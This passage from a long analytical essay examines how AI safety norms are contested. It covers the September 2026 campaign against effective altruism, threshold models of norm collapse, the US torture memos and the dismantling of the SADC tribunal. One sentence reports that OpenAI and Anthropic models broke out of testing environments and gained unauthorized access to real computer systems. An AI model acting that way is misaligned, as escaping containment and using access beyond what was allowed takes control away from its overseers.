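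Some opponents of regulation have been inconsistent about China. Johnston (2026), in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, found suspicious similarities among posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers attacking the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced chips from China. People whose main fear is Chinese AI would normally support such a bill. There are respectable arguments against it, such as that selling chips to Chinese companies keeps them dependent on American suppliers. The influencers' motives have no bearing on whether safety rules would help China.

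Researchers could test this by comparing how long developers took to release finished models before and after California's law came into force, and by tracking whether Chinese developers gained ground. The comparison would be rough because the same companies sell the same models everywhere, so there is no unregulated group of frontier developers to compare them with.

### Extinction and present harms

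The last charge comes mostly from people who want more regulation. The AI Now Institute argues that fears of extinction became the main focus in 2023 and "often eclipsed" the harms companies were already causing. It also argues that these fears drew attention away from enforcing existing laws, and that they brought governments closer to the industry because most safety work was voluntary and relied on the companies' own expertise.

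Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, shows that the disagreement affects the content of rules. The Biden White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated safety as protection from harm in ordinary use, including discrimination, and called for independent audits. California's SB 1047 focused on mass casualties and enormous financial damage. A model could satisfy one standard and fail the other. Wang asks "safety for whom?" and quotes Vice President Kamala Harris, who asked in 2023 whether explicit deepfakes made by an abusive partner were not "existential" for the woman depicted.

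In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, MacCarthy (2025) welcomed the Paris summit's neglect of extinction risk and called such fears a distraction. Yet he wants government institutes to keep testing frontier models, because those models could help amateurs make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. He also wants tests for bias. He is disputing how AI safety norms should be applied, specifically which dangers count and which come first.

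MacCarthy's list also suggests a reply. Two of the dangers he calls "real" are among those that California's SB 53 covers, and people can support testing for them without believing that AI threatens humanity with extinction. In the newsletter Interconnects, an AI researcher doubts that AI will soon improve itself explosively, but suggests that the biggest short-term risk could be developers failing to take safety seriously enough.

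Critics who make this charge also assume that attention to one danger comes at the expense of another. In Fortune's (2026) account, anger about present harms seems to have helped the warning about extinction. When Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, data centers were not yet a political issue and there was no public anger for the warning to build on. By September 2026 there was a lot of public anger, and a similar warning spread much faster. A skeptic could answer that the warning then took over a debate that should have been about jobs and electricity.

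Officials who stopped talking about extinction did not clearly turn to other harms. After Paris, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and MacCarthy worried that it might now neglect bias too. The Trump administration revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had covered civil rights and labor as well as biological weapons.

The charge is most convincing for 2023, when a few summits and grants set the agenda. A count of state laws and enforcement actions on fraud, discrimination and deepfakes would show whether it still holds. The critics would have good evidence if states that passed frontier AI laws did less about those harms than similar states without such laws.

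### Three weeks in September 2026

For years people had made these charges mainly in policy papers, speeches and blog posts. In September 2026 the federal government and its allies turned one of the charges into a public campaign within days.

That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies endorsed pacing development.

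On September 8 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation on X, writing that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

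Skeptics had long suspected that AI companies advertise their products by calling them dangerous, and Coxon denied that the warning was a "marketing stunt." His denial is credible because, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, he gave up his Anthropic shares to leave. The shares were probably worth a great deal, since Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time.

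Amodei's essay on pacing appeared that Saturday, September 12. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agreed with it within hours. The leaders of four rival AI developers were briefly all asking in public to go slower.

The administration answered early the next week. On Monday, Trump told Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that the idea of an AI takeover was "a hoax." A Pentagon account posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism," and the White House reposted it. Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian." By Thursday, Gold (2026) was reporting in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

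The following week, a memo about the movement circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it for Axios and report in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that it was written by a political adviser to Trump from outside the White House. The adviser claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families." The shrimp line refers to effective altruists who worry about the suffering of farmed animals. The adviser also brought up abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, without directly tying any of them to Amodei, but named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the movement's network and noted that Daniela Amodei's husband had once led a philanthropy that worked on AI safety.

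Little of this criticism concerns whether developers should test their models. The label "effective altruism" unites people with different grievances, as "gender" did in the campaign against the Istanbul Convention. A voter who opposes abortion and a rancher who dislikes vegans can both reject effective altruism without having any opinion on AI. The attack disputes the norm's validity indirectly, by discrediting the people who promote it and rarely mentioning the norm itself.

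Defenders found the charge awkward to answer. Anthropic had already been distancing itself from effective altruism, and Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Such a denial may be accurate, but it keeps attention on who belongs to the movement. The philosopher Peter Singer, who helped start the movement, instead defended its charity in a reply that Jamil (2026) published as *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*. He cited $1.4 billion that donors had directed to programs expected to save more than 340,000 lives. That answers the accusation of cultishness fairly well but has little to do with AI.

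The label also fits its targets badly. Altman and Musk called for the same slowdown as Amodei, and neither is known as an effective altruist. The hostility also extended beyond Trump's supporters. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Axios that the movement's beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous."

### Johnston's analysis of the campaign on X

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) investigated whether the criticism that followed Coxon's resignation was spontaneous. With the help of AI tools, he ran targeted keyword searches on X, collected more than 10,000 posts and identified dozens of accounts spreading the criticism. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult," linking AI safety to the "woke left," criticizing METR (a nonprofit that tests AI models), and claiming that existing liability law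 makes new regulation unnecessary.

Versions of these arguments had long existed, but Johnston found that each one spiked immediately after Coxon resigned. He thinks Amodei's essay, which came four days later, probably explains the attention to METR.

Many of the most active accounts had ties to the industry or the government. They included the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, and the advocacy groups Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future, as well as the *All-In* podcast, which has ties to the White House. Other heavy posters, such as the commentators Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, had no known connection to the industry. A few were on the left, including Jim Stewartson, who dismisses fears about AI safety as industry hype.

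The analysis is good evidence that organizations with a stake in AI policy helped spread these arguments when regulation had become more likely, but it can't show that they coordinated. Coxon's posts eventually had more than 173 million views, and people who disliked the message would have answered at about the same time even without speaking to one another. A shared funder is a reason to suspect coordination, but funders also tend to support people who already agree with them.

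Johnston looked for accounts that were promoting the criticism, so we cannot estimate from his results what share of all the criticism on X came from people with industry ties. If he applied the same method to supporters of AI safety, he would probably find a spike in the same week and many accounts with common donors. Johnston partly concedes this, writing that many well-funded groups are trying to spread their message about AI risk.

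The memo and Gold's reporting suggest that people around the president planned their own messages, but neither shows that the podcasters and investors were following instructions. Payment records, shared drafts or nearly identical posts published minutes apart would be much stronger evidence of that.

Johnston founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that presses AI companies to keep their safety promises, so an industry plot would be a convenient finding for the group. That is a reason to check his method, which has the same weakness as Sacks's argument about the "Doomer Industrial Complex." Sacks started from a map of donors and concluded that the public's distrust of AI was artificial. A reader could likewise start from Johnston's map of accounts and conclude that the distrust of AI safety is artificial, but Adams and Stewartson would probably have posted much the same things without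 any help from the industry.

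## How public support for a norm can collapse or surge

People's posts on X show what they are willing to say in public, which can differ from what they think. An engineer might consider her company's safety tests a waste of time but praise them in meetings because her colleagues seem to believe in them. If enough of those colleagues are also pretending, the testing norm is much weaker than it looks, and a small event could expose that.

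### Hiding one's opinion

The engineer's behavior is an example of preference falsification, which means misstating what you want because you expect others to punish you for the truth. The economist Timur Kuran used the idea in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) to explain why some revolutions surprise nearly everyone. People who come to dislike their government keep quiet while the opposition looks weak, so the government appears secure. Then a minor event makes the opposition look slightly bigger, a few more people speak up, and support for the government collapses. Kuran later told the writer Yascha Mounk that people don't like falsifying their preferences because they give something up by doing it, which would explain why they stop once honesty looks safe.

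People can also misjudge what others believe even when they are honest about their own views. In 1968, for example, most white Americans substantially overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation (Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin, *From Extreme to Mainstream*, 2020).

Recent evidence suggests that people hide their views. *Narratives of Migration and Political Polarization* (Levi, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2025) compared private and public preferences in a representative sample of 1,226 Germans. Respondents avoided endorsing anti-migration narratives in public, especially those on the left or in the center.

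### The threshold model

Hidden discontent does not always spread once somebody voices it. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) showed that small differences between people can greatly affect whether it spreads. In this model, everyone has a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person does. For example, the risk of arrest falls as a riot grows, so cautious people wait for a bigger crowd.

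In Granovetter's example, each of 100 people in a square will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. These thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would end after the first person broke a window, because nobody would be willing to join a single rioter. Granovetter points out that a newspaper would blame the full riot on a crowd of radicals and the broken window on one troublemaker among solid citizens, although the two crowds are almost identical.

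In general, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and let r(t) be the share who have joined by step t. Then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)). If 60 percent have joined by one step, everyone whose threshold is 60 percent or lower will have joined by the next. The process stops when it reaches a share r for which F(r) = r, because everyone willing to join a group of that size is already in it.

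The same arithmetic applies to companies. In an invented example, ten developers have promised to let outsiders test their models, and nine of them would abandon the promise if enough others did so first. Company A would abandon it even if no others had. B would wait for one other company, C and D for two, E for four, F for five, G for six, H for seven and I for eight. J would never abandon it.

| Invented case | Who drops the promise, in order | Total |
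|---|---|---|
| Thresholds as described | A; B; C and D; E; F; G; H; I | 9 |
| E waits for five others instead of four | A; B; C and D | 4 |
| E waits for five, but the others count A, the market leader, as three companies | A; B, C and D; E, F and G; H and I | 9 |

Because E is slightly more cautious, five companies that would otherwise have left stay in the agreement, and an observer would probably credit all five with principles they don't have. E's caution doesn't help if A matters more than the others, so Finnemore and Sikkink's point about critical actors applies to collapse as well as to adoption. All ten companies keep the promise until A breaks it, so an observer can't tell from their behavior which row of the table they are in.

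Real decisions are less mechanical than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, reran Granovetter's model with a small chance that each person acts too early or too late. In one of their settings, a person with a threshold of 2 who sees one rioter has about a 45 percent chance of joining at the next step, so a single gap in the thresholds seldom stops the crowd for long. Adding this randomness removed most of the unpredictability in Granovetter's original example. It could even start a riot in a group with no one at a threshold of 0. These effects were stronger in larger groups and might be modest among ten companies. Still, a promise that survives only because E is cautious depends on E staying cautious every time the question comes up.

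Granovetter's paper contained no empirical test. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) ran one in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*. They created small societies whose members' preferences gradually moved away from an established norm. A threshold model correctly predicted whether the norm would change in 96 percent of these societies. The people who started the change tended to be more comfortable with risk and to dislike conformity more. When participants could set the penalty for nonconformity themselves, they set it too high and got stuck with norms that harmed them.

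The wish to conform can preserve a norm long after people stop believing in it. In *Social Norms and Social Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Shadmehr (2023) similarly conclude, on theoretical grounds, that behavior as a whole changes more slowly than beliefs about how one should behave. A norm that people no longer believe in may collapse suddenly, but it may also fade slowly.

### Learning that others agree

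People learn from an election what their neighbors think. In the weeks around the 2016 US presidential election, Bursztyn and colleagues asked online participants whether they would authorize a donation to an anti-immigration organization. Those who expected a surveyor to see their answer authorized it less often than those who expected anonymity. The gap disappeared when participants came to think that Donald Trump was more popular, either because the researchers had told them so or because he had just won.

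The main experiment followed in 2018, with 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area. Trump had won the metropolitan area and Hillary Clinton had won the city's county, so the researchers could truthfully tell half the participants that Trump had won locally and the other half that Clinton had. Participants could earn an extra dollar by authorizing a donation to the Federation for American Immigration Reform, which wants much less immigration. The researchers promised half of the participants anonymity and let the rest believe that a website for local participants might show their names beside their decisions.

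Later that year, 1,830 Democrats from across the country each divided $2 between themselves and someone who had authorized the donation. They knew who had won in the donor's area and whether the donor had expected anonymity.

| | Clinton won, private | Clinton won, public | Trump won, private | Trump won, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh-area participants who authorized the donation | 30% | 20% | 31% | 33% |
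| Average amount Democrats gave a donor | $0.78 | $0.81 | $0.78 | $0.88 |
| Democrats who gave a donor nothing | 18% | 21% | 22% | 8% |

Private donations hardly differed, so the news about Trump seems to have made people who were already hostile to immigrants more willing to show it, without making anyone more hostile. People who heard this news also guessed that more of their neighbors agreed with a strongly anti-immigrant statement. Their average guess was 50 percent, compared with 43 percent among those who heard that Clinton had won.

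The Democrats' leniency matters just as much to a norm's survival. Someone who donated publicly in a Trump area might have been trying to fit in, so the Democrats were less sure that the donor was really xenophobic and punished the donor less. News that a norm is unpopular can therefore weaken it by encouraging people to break it and discouraging others from objecting.

The Pittsburgh results alone can't show whether Trump's victory removed a stigma or Clinton's created one, though the 2016 experiment suggests that Trump's removed one. The same researchers found a similar pattern when they varied how popular anti-Muslim views seemed. These checks are useful, but an independent replication would be more convincing.

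Restoring a stigma may be harder than removing it. *Re-stigmatizing the radical right*, a survey experiment in Spain, found that simple attempts to make a normalized party unacceptable again had no effect or the opposite effect. It describes normalization as a "one-way street." The messages may have been too weak, but the result is a reason not to rely too heavily on the threshold model. In the invented example, the model predicts that if A renewed its promise after nine companies had left, I, H, G, F and E would return one after another. Real companies might well stay out because they had seen that they could leave without much damage to their reputations.

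### A respectable reason to dissent

Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2023) found in *Justifying Dissent* that people more readily voice a view they think is unpopular when they can point to a respectable reason for it, which gives them "social cover." The researchers had liberals read a *Washington Post* article in which a criminologist argued that putting more police on the street reduces violent crime. Participants who joined a campaign against defunding the police could then post a tweet promoting it. One version of the tweet implied that they had read the article before joining, and the other that they had read it afterward. Both were true, because the researchers showed everyone the article twice.

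Across two preregistered waves a year apart, participants were 11 percentage points more likely to post the tweet that gave them the excuse than the one that did not. Since everyone had read the article, persuasion cannot explain the difference. The wording made no difference when the tweets supported less stigmatized causes. Other participants then judged the people who had tweeted and could deny them a $1 bonus. They denied it to 47 percent of those whose tweet lacked the excuse, and the rate was 7 percentage points lower when the tweet included it.

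Conservatives behaved similarly. They watched a clip of the Fox News host Tucker Carlson linking illegal immigration to violent crime, and could then tweet in favor of deporting all illegal immigrants from Mexico. About 47 percent posted the tweet without the excuse, and the share was 17 points higher with it.

The argument that safety rules hold back innovation and help China could give an executive the same kind of cover. An executive who wants to skip outside testing because it costs money would look greedy if they said so. Citing competition with China suggests a better motive, and colleagues cannot easily tell which motive is real. The argument could therefore spread through an industry without changing anyone's private opinion of testing. This is an inference, since none of these experiments concerned AI. Some people also find the argument persuasive on its merits.

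Social cover works only if listeners believe the reason a speaker cites could have changed the speaker's mind. Bursztyn and colleagues warn that an obscure source may fail, and that a source known for its extreme readers may make the speaker look worse. Prominent people provide better cover because anyone could have heard them without seeking out the argument. An executive is therefore safer repeating what Vice President Vance said in Paris than quoting an anonymous X account.

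Supporters of AI safety can weaken this cover by showing that an argument comes from people with a financial interest in it, but this may also silence honest critics. At the time of the police experiment, only 25 percent of Democrats privately wanted to cut police funding, yet many of the others hesitated to say they didn't. The label "effective altruist" could similarly silence people on the other side. A Republican official who favors testing might keep quiet for fear of sounding like a member of the movement.

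Social cover and election results may also work in sequence. A few people use a respectable reason to voice an unpopular view, and they persuade some of those who hear them. An election then reveals how many people have come to agree, and the view enters the mainstream. Preference falsification could thus lead to a real change of opinion, although the researchers only suggest this possibility and did not test the whole sequence.

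### How large a minority has to be

Some people will not conform, no matter how unpopular they are. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) measured how many such people it takes to overturn a convention. The researchers divided 194 online participants into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs looked at a picture of a face and each person typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one.

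In five groups, the confederates made up 21 percent or less, and on average only 6 percent of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, the confederates made up 25 to 31 percent, and between 72 and 100 percent of the others adopted the new name. In one pair of groups that differed by a single confederate, the confederates succeeded only in the group with the extra one.

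Centola and colleagues say they do not expect the 25 percent threshold to be universal, though campaigners sometimes treat it as a law of social change. Participants in their experiment had no attachment to the name they were using, whereas people may feel strongly about a real norm. When the researchers simulated a bias toward the old convention, the minority needed to overturn it was only slightly larger. The minority could also be smaller when people had short memories, since they forgot the old convention sooner.

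Other estimates vary widely. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) gives a range of 3.5 to 40 percent across studies, and *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) reports that tipping points are a robust finding but that their level depends on who meets whom and how people think. Finnemore and Sikkink's estimate of a third of countries falls within that range, but so would almost any plausible guess. The experiments support the idea that a committed minority can suddenly succeed after a long period of apparent failure, but they do not show how close any actual campaign is to its tipping point.

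### Surges in support of a norm

A norm can gain open support in the same way. Engineers who privately want slower development may keep quiet because they think their colleagues would laugh at them. A letter with a thousand signatures shows them how many people agree, as the election result did in Pittsburgh. One person with a threshold of 0 may be enough to start the process. The wave of concern that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation looks like an example, though many people may have been reacting independently to the same news.

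A chief executive who wants to delay a risky model may fear that investors will call the delay a sign of weakness. If a law requires an outside evaluation, or a respected institute asks for more time, the executive can cite that as a respectable reason for the delay. Safety laws may therefore help cautious executives even if the fines for breaking them are small.

Public support gained this way may be insincere. Some employees will sign a popular letter to avoid awkward questions, just as some people once praised governments they disliked. Anonymous surveys before and after an event like Coxon's resignation would help distinguish people who changed their minds from those who only changed what they said.

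### From individuals to companies and states

Participants in the donation experiments made private decisions worth a dollar or two. A company that drops a safety promise may lose contracts and its best researchers or face lawsuits, and it decides through managers, lawyers and a board. It also has no single private opinion to hide. Its safety team may believe in testing while its sales team does not, so a policy change can mean that one group gained power over the other, without anyone changing their mind or revealing a hidden view.

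The naming experiment rewarded people for matching their partners, but a developer may profit from being different. If every competitor stopped testing, the last company still testing might win hospitals and banks as customers. A simple threshold model does not allow for a company that has a reason to keep testing as others stop, so it would need to be extended to include one.

The one-quarter threshold is also hard to apply to a group as small as ten companies, because Centola and colleagues found that their predictions became exact only in populations of more than about 1,000. Their participants were anonymous and had equal influence, whereas frontier developers know which company is abandoning a norm and how much that company matters. Unlike the participants, developers can also negotiate, sign contracts with one another and ask governments to bind them all. A law like California's also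 binds each developer no matter how many others ignore it.

The evidence is even thinner for states. No country has followed Turkey out of the Istanbul Convention. A threshold model could explain this if no government was willing to be the second to leave, but it could be explained equally well if the other members valued the treaty or found it harder to leave. Only direct evidence about what governments would do if others left could distinguish between these explanations.

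The findings apply more safely to individuals within these organizations, such as an engineer deciding whether to object in a meeting or a legislator deciding whether to defend a testing law. Even for individuals, it is easy to attribute a collapse to preference falsification afterward, because nobody can go back and ask people what they were hiding. To use the concept to predict the fate of an AI safety norm, a researcher would need to survey developers' staff anonymously while the norm still looked secure.

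## Exceptions and weakened courts: two human rights cases

Threshold models count the people who openly abandon a norm, but officials can also make a norm ineffective while still praising it. Two governments did this without saying they opposed human rights. After 2001, U.S. government lawyers defined torture so narrowly that the government's interrogations fell outside the ban. Zimbabwe's government lost a case in a regional court over its seizure of white-owned farms, then spent several years putting the court out of action.

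### How American lawyers narrowed the definition of torture

Few norms looked safer than the ban on torture. By 2000, more than 120 countries had ratified the UN Convention against Torture, which allows no exceptions, even in war. Compliance was weaker, and many of these countries still tortured prisoners. The United States helped draft the treaty and ratified it in 1994. *Breaking the Ban?* (Schmidt and Sikkink, 2019) quotes the 1999 US report to a UN committee: "No exceptional circumstances may be invoked as a justification of torture."

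After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the CIA wanted to use harsher methods on suspected members of al-Qaeda. American law punishes officials who torture abroad, and it defines torture as an act "specifically intended to inflict severe physical or mental pain or suffering." It does not define "severe." The Office of Legal Counsel, part of the Justice Department, interprets the law for the rest of the executive branch. On August 1, 2002, it supplied a definition in a secret memo, *Standards of Conduct for Interrogation under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (2002).

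The lawyers found the phrase "severe pain" elsewhere in federal law, in statutes on health benefits. Those statutes list severe pain among the symptoms of a medical emergency, meaning a condition that could seriously damage the patient's organs or bodily functions without prompt treatment. They concluded from this that physical pain amounts to torture only if it matches the pain of a serious injury, "such as organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death." The inference is poor because the health statutes treat severe pain only as a sign that an organ might be failing, and many patients with severe pain have nothing so serious.

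Mental suffering had to cause lasting harm, for example over months or years. The lawyers also read "specifically intended" strictly. In theory, an interrogator who knew a method would cause severe pain but had a different objective lacked the necessary intent. They admitted a jury would probably infer the intent anyway.

In case a court rejected their definition, they also argued that prosecuting an interrogator might unconstitutionally interfere with the president's power to wage war, and that the interrogator might plead necessity or self-defense.

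On the same day, the office approved the CIA's plan for a prisoner named Abu Zubaydah. The plan included confining him in a box with insects and waterboarding him, which means pouring water over his covered face to make him feel that he is drowning. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Interrogation of al Qaeda Operative* (2002) concluded that none of this would violate the torture statute.

### Exception or rejection?

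In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, officials presented all this as a dispute over application. The political scientist Simon Pratt largely accepts that description in *Normative Transformation, Prohibitions, and International Politics*. He points out that the people responsible never argued that the ban was wrong, only that it did not cover their acts. Schmidt and Sikkink disagree and call the policy "covert validity contestation," a hidden attack on the norm itself.

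The 2002 memo contains both kinds of argument. The organ-failure standard is a claim about what counts as torture, but the argument from presidential power would protect an interrogator even if everyone agreed that he had tortured someone. An absolute ban can't coexist with a general exception for presidents at war. Schmidt and Sikkink are therefore right about what the lawyers wrote, and Pratt is right about how officials defended themselves in public.

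From late 2001 to early 2009, the CIA held at least 119 prisoners with the help of some forty governments. In *CIA Black Sites and the Anti-Torture Norm*, Keating names Poland, Lithuania, Romania and Thailand among the hosts of the agency's secret prisons. When the prisons caused an uproar in Europe in 2005, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice said that the United States did not "permit, tolerate, or condone torture under any circumstances." The next year the government set up a group of experts to travel abroad and defend its treatment of prisoners.

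An article in Jadaliyya, an online magazine about the Middle East, argues that the effort to make torture look legal distinguishes American practice from that of authoritarian governments. By Finnemore and Sikkink's reasoning about excuses, that effort suggests the norm against torture still had some force, since a government doesn't need a legal theory to defend conduct that nobody condemns. But secrecy also protected the theory, because other governments could not object to a definition of torture they had never seen.

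The memo became public in June 2004, soon after photographs were published showing American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. According to the Justice Department's ethics office, the Office of Professional Responsibility, the *Washington Post* reported on the memo on June 8 and posted the full text five days later. The department withdrew the memo that month.

The replacement, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Definition of Torture Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340–2340A* (2004), opens with the words "Torture is abhorrent." It rejects the organ-failure standard and drops the discussion of presidential power as unnecessary. In a footnote, however, the office added that it had reviewed its earlier opinions on the treatment of detainees and did not believe that any of their conclusions would change. The broader definition therefore forbade nothing that the office had already approved. According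 to Schmidt and Sikkink, torture in secret prisons and other detention centers continued until late 2007.

### McKeown's argument that the norm was regressing

Ryder McKeown thought the damage went beyond a series of violations. *Norm regress* (McKeown 2007), a thesis that became an article two years later, describes the leading Bush officials as "norm revisionists" who changed what their country thought it was allowed to do. They described torture as a necessary tool in the war on terror, and Americans came to accept it as useful and legitimate. McKeown called this a crisis of legitimacy for the norm against torture within the United States, one that might become international if other liberal states also tortured.

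McKeown was partly criticizing other scholars for having a "nice norm bias" and assuming that norms like this one were safe once internalized. McKeown also compared the officials to the campaigners who had won a treaty against landmines, but the officials had turned a humanitarian issue back into a security issue.

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, liked the comparison but doubted the evidence. Her main objection, in *Death to Norms* (Duck of Minerva, 2012), was that McKeown relied too heavily on the apathy of the American public, when the reactions of other governments would be a better test of an international norm. Carpenter also noted that a violator may lose its moral authority without harming the norm.

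In *Contesting the International Illegitimacy of Torture*, Keating asks whether the American defection started a cascade toward a more lenient definition. Schmidt and Sikkink's study of the treaty record suggests it did not. No country withdrew from the Convention against Torture, and membership had grown to 162 by 2017. A larger share of the new members opted out of scrutiny by the treaty's committee, and four rejected its definition of torture where it conflicted with their own laws, as the United States had done in 1994. But other members also became stricter about such opt-outs. They had seldom objected before 2000, but twenty-six countries did so afterward. Qatar withdrew its reservations, perhaps as a result.

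Schmidt and Sikkink found that the countries that had helped the CIA seem to have committed more human rights abuses afterward, especially where domestic legal institutions were weak. Their security services may have picked up bad habits from working with the CIA or used the cooperation as cover. Alternatively, governments willing to help with kidnappings may already have been becoming more abusive.

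### What recovered in the United States

Two days after taking office in January 2009, President Barack Obama issued an executive order that limited interrogators of prisoners in armed conflicts to the methods in the Army's field manual. The order also required the CIA to close its detention sites and barred interrogators from relying on the Bush-era legal opinions. *How Norms Die* (Kutz, 2014) suggests that Obama had arguably "resuscitated" the norm against torture, which would mean that a norm can lie dormant and return.

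The next president could have revoked the order. In 2015 Congress made that harder by writing the field manual's limits into a statute that covers both the CIA and the military. The Senate backed the measure 78 to 21. The Pentagon can still revise the manual, so the executive branch keeps some power to decide what is lawful.

Donald Trump threatened these protections during the 2016 campaign by promising to bring back "a hell of a lot worse than waterboarding," and his administration drafted an order to return to the earlier policies. Members of Congress and much of the national security establishment resisted. When Schmidt and Sikkink published their study in 2019, the administration had not put any torture policy into effect.

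Pratt attributes the end of the interrogation program to opposition in the bureaucracy and in Congress, and contrasts it with targeted killing. The United States has long prohibited assassination, but after 2001 the CIA began killing named suspects with drones. That practice became routine, and the United Kingdom adopted it too. The same government opened both exceptions in the same period, but one closed and the other became permanent, so the end of an emergency is not enough to restore a norm.

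Public opinion recovered less than the law did. Schmidt and Sikkink report that Americans became more favorable to torture after 2001. *How Norms Die: A Response* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2014), a reply to Kutz, describes polls suggesting that most Americans found torture acceptable as the best evidence that the norm was dead. In a January 2017 Pew Research Center survey, 48 percent of respondents said that torture was acceptable in some circumstances and 49 percent said that it never was.

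Kutz gives a reason to worry about this gap. He thinks limits on the use of force survive best among professionals who are somewhat insulated from politics, such as military lawyers and career intelligence officers. In a democracy, a frightened public and leaders who invoke the national interest can overrule these professionals. On that account, the 2015 statute would be most vulnerable just after another large terrorist attack.

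Accountability hardly recovered. In 2005 the Bush administration had obtained a law that Schmidt and Sikkink describe as retroactive immunity for all US officials. A draft report by the Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility found the legal analysis in the 2002 memo inconsistent with the department's professional standards. David Margolis, a senior career lawyer at the department, overruled the office's plan to refer the lawyers who wrote the memo to the bar for discipline. He decided that they had shown poor judgment but had not committed misconduct. Jay Bybee, who signed the memo, had already become a federal appeals judge. In 2012 the department closed its last criminal investigation into deaths in CIA custody without charging anyone. In 2018 Gina Haspel, who had been deeply involved in the program, became director of the CIA.

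On August 1, 2014, twelve years after the two memos, Obama told reporters, "We tortured some folks." Many of those responsible still deny it. McKeown was right that the norm against torture had lost support among the American public, but claims that it had died were premature, which fits Percy and Sandholtz's argument that norms rarely die. Although the ban returned, an official thinking of breaking it in the next emergency can see that nobody went to prison for approving or running the CIA's program.

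### The tribunal that ruled against Zimbabwe

The Southern African Development Community (SADC), a regional organization which then had fifteen members, had a tribunal where individuals could sue governments. Its members had not been especially eager for one, but they wanted European aid, and European donors doubted that the region's economies could integrate without a credible court. A book discussed by the British International Studies Association describes how African governments made shallow commitments like this to preempt donor pressure, and how some of those commitments later had unexpected effects.

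An unexpected case came from Mike Campbell, a white farmer in Zimbabwe, who sued in October 2007 to stop the government from taking his farm. Another 77 farmers joined him. After the tribunal ordered Zimbabwe to leave him alone while the case continued, supporters of President Robert Mugabe kidnapped Campbell and his son-in-law, beat them and burned the farm. *Backlash against International Courts in West, East and Southern Africa* (Alter, Gathii and Helfer, 2016) reconstructs the case and its aftermath from documents and interviews with judges, officials and lawyers.

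In November 2008 the judges ruled that Zimbabwe had denied the farmers access to the courts, discriminated against them by race and failed to compensate them fairly. Zimbabwe had answered the charge of discrimination by saying that most large landowners were white because of colonial history. The judges accepted that giving land to the poor might be legitimate, but found that most of it had gone to members of the ruling party. One judge dissented from the finding of racial discrimination. According to Alter and colleagues, a ruling limited to access to the courts would have been mostly symbolic, whereas this one challenged Mugabe's main policy.

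Mugabe called the farmers' appeal to the tribunal "absolute nonsense." When the judges found Zimbabwe in contempt in June 2009, his justice minister, Patrick Chinamasa, told the other governments that the tribunal had never legally existed because too few of them had ratified its founding protocol. An outside legal expert later rejected this argument, but it had already disrupted a meeting where ministers were supposed to discuss how to respond to Zimbabwe's disobedience.

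When SADC's leaders met in August 2010, the terms of five judges on its tribunal were about to expire. The leaders ordered a review of the tribunal's role and made no appointments, which left four judges, too few to accept new cases. Zimbabwean officials told the press that SADC had suspended the tribunal. SADC's executive secretary replied that "no one took a decision to suspend the Tribunal." This was formally true, but it made little difference to anyone who wanted to file a complaint.

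Zimbabwe then blocked every compromise. In 2011 the justice ministers recommended reappointing the judges, and the leaders declined. In 2012 the ministers proposed a weaker tribunal that would still hear individual complaints. The official statement from that year's summit instead called for a court limited to disputes between governments. Several people told the researchers that Zimbabwe had worked with SADC staff to alter the statement. By mid-2013 the contracts of the remaining judges and staff had expired.

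In August 2014 the leaders adopted a new protocol that doesn't allow complaints from individuals, so no one in the region can bring another case like Campbell's. Nine of the leaders signed it, and a former judge called the resulting court "toothless and useless." Zimbabwe never managed to overturn the original rulings, though, and Campbell's lawyers eventually used South African courts to collect about $20,000.

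### Two other courts under attack

Governments in West and East Africa also attacked their regional courts after losing cases. All three courts were new and accepted complaints from individuals, and in all three regions the governments could change a court's powers only by consensus.

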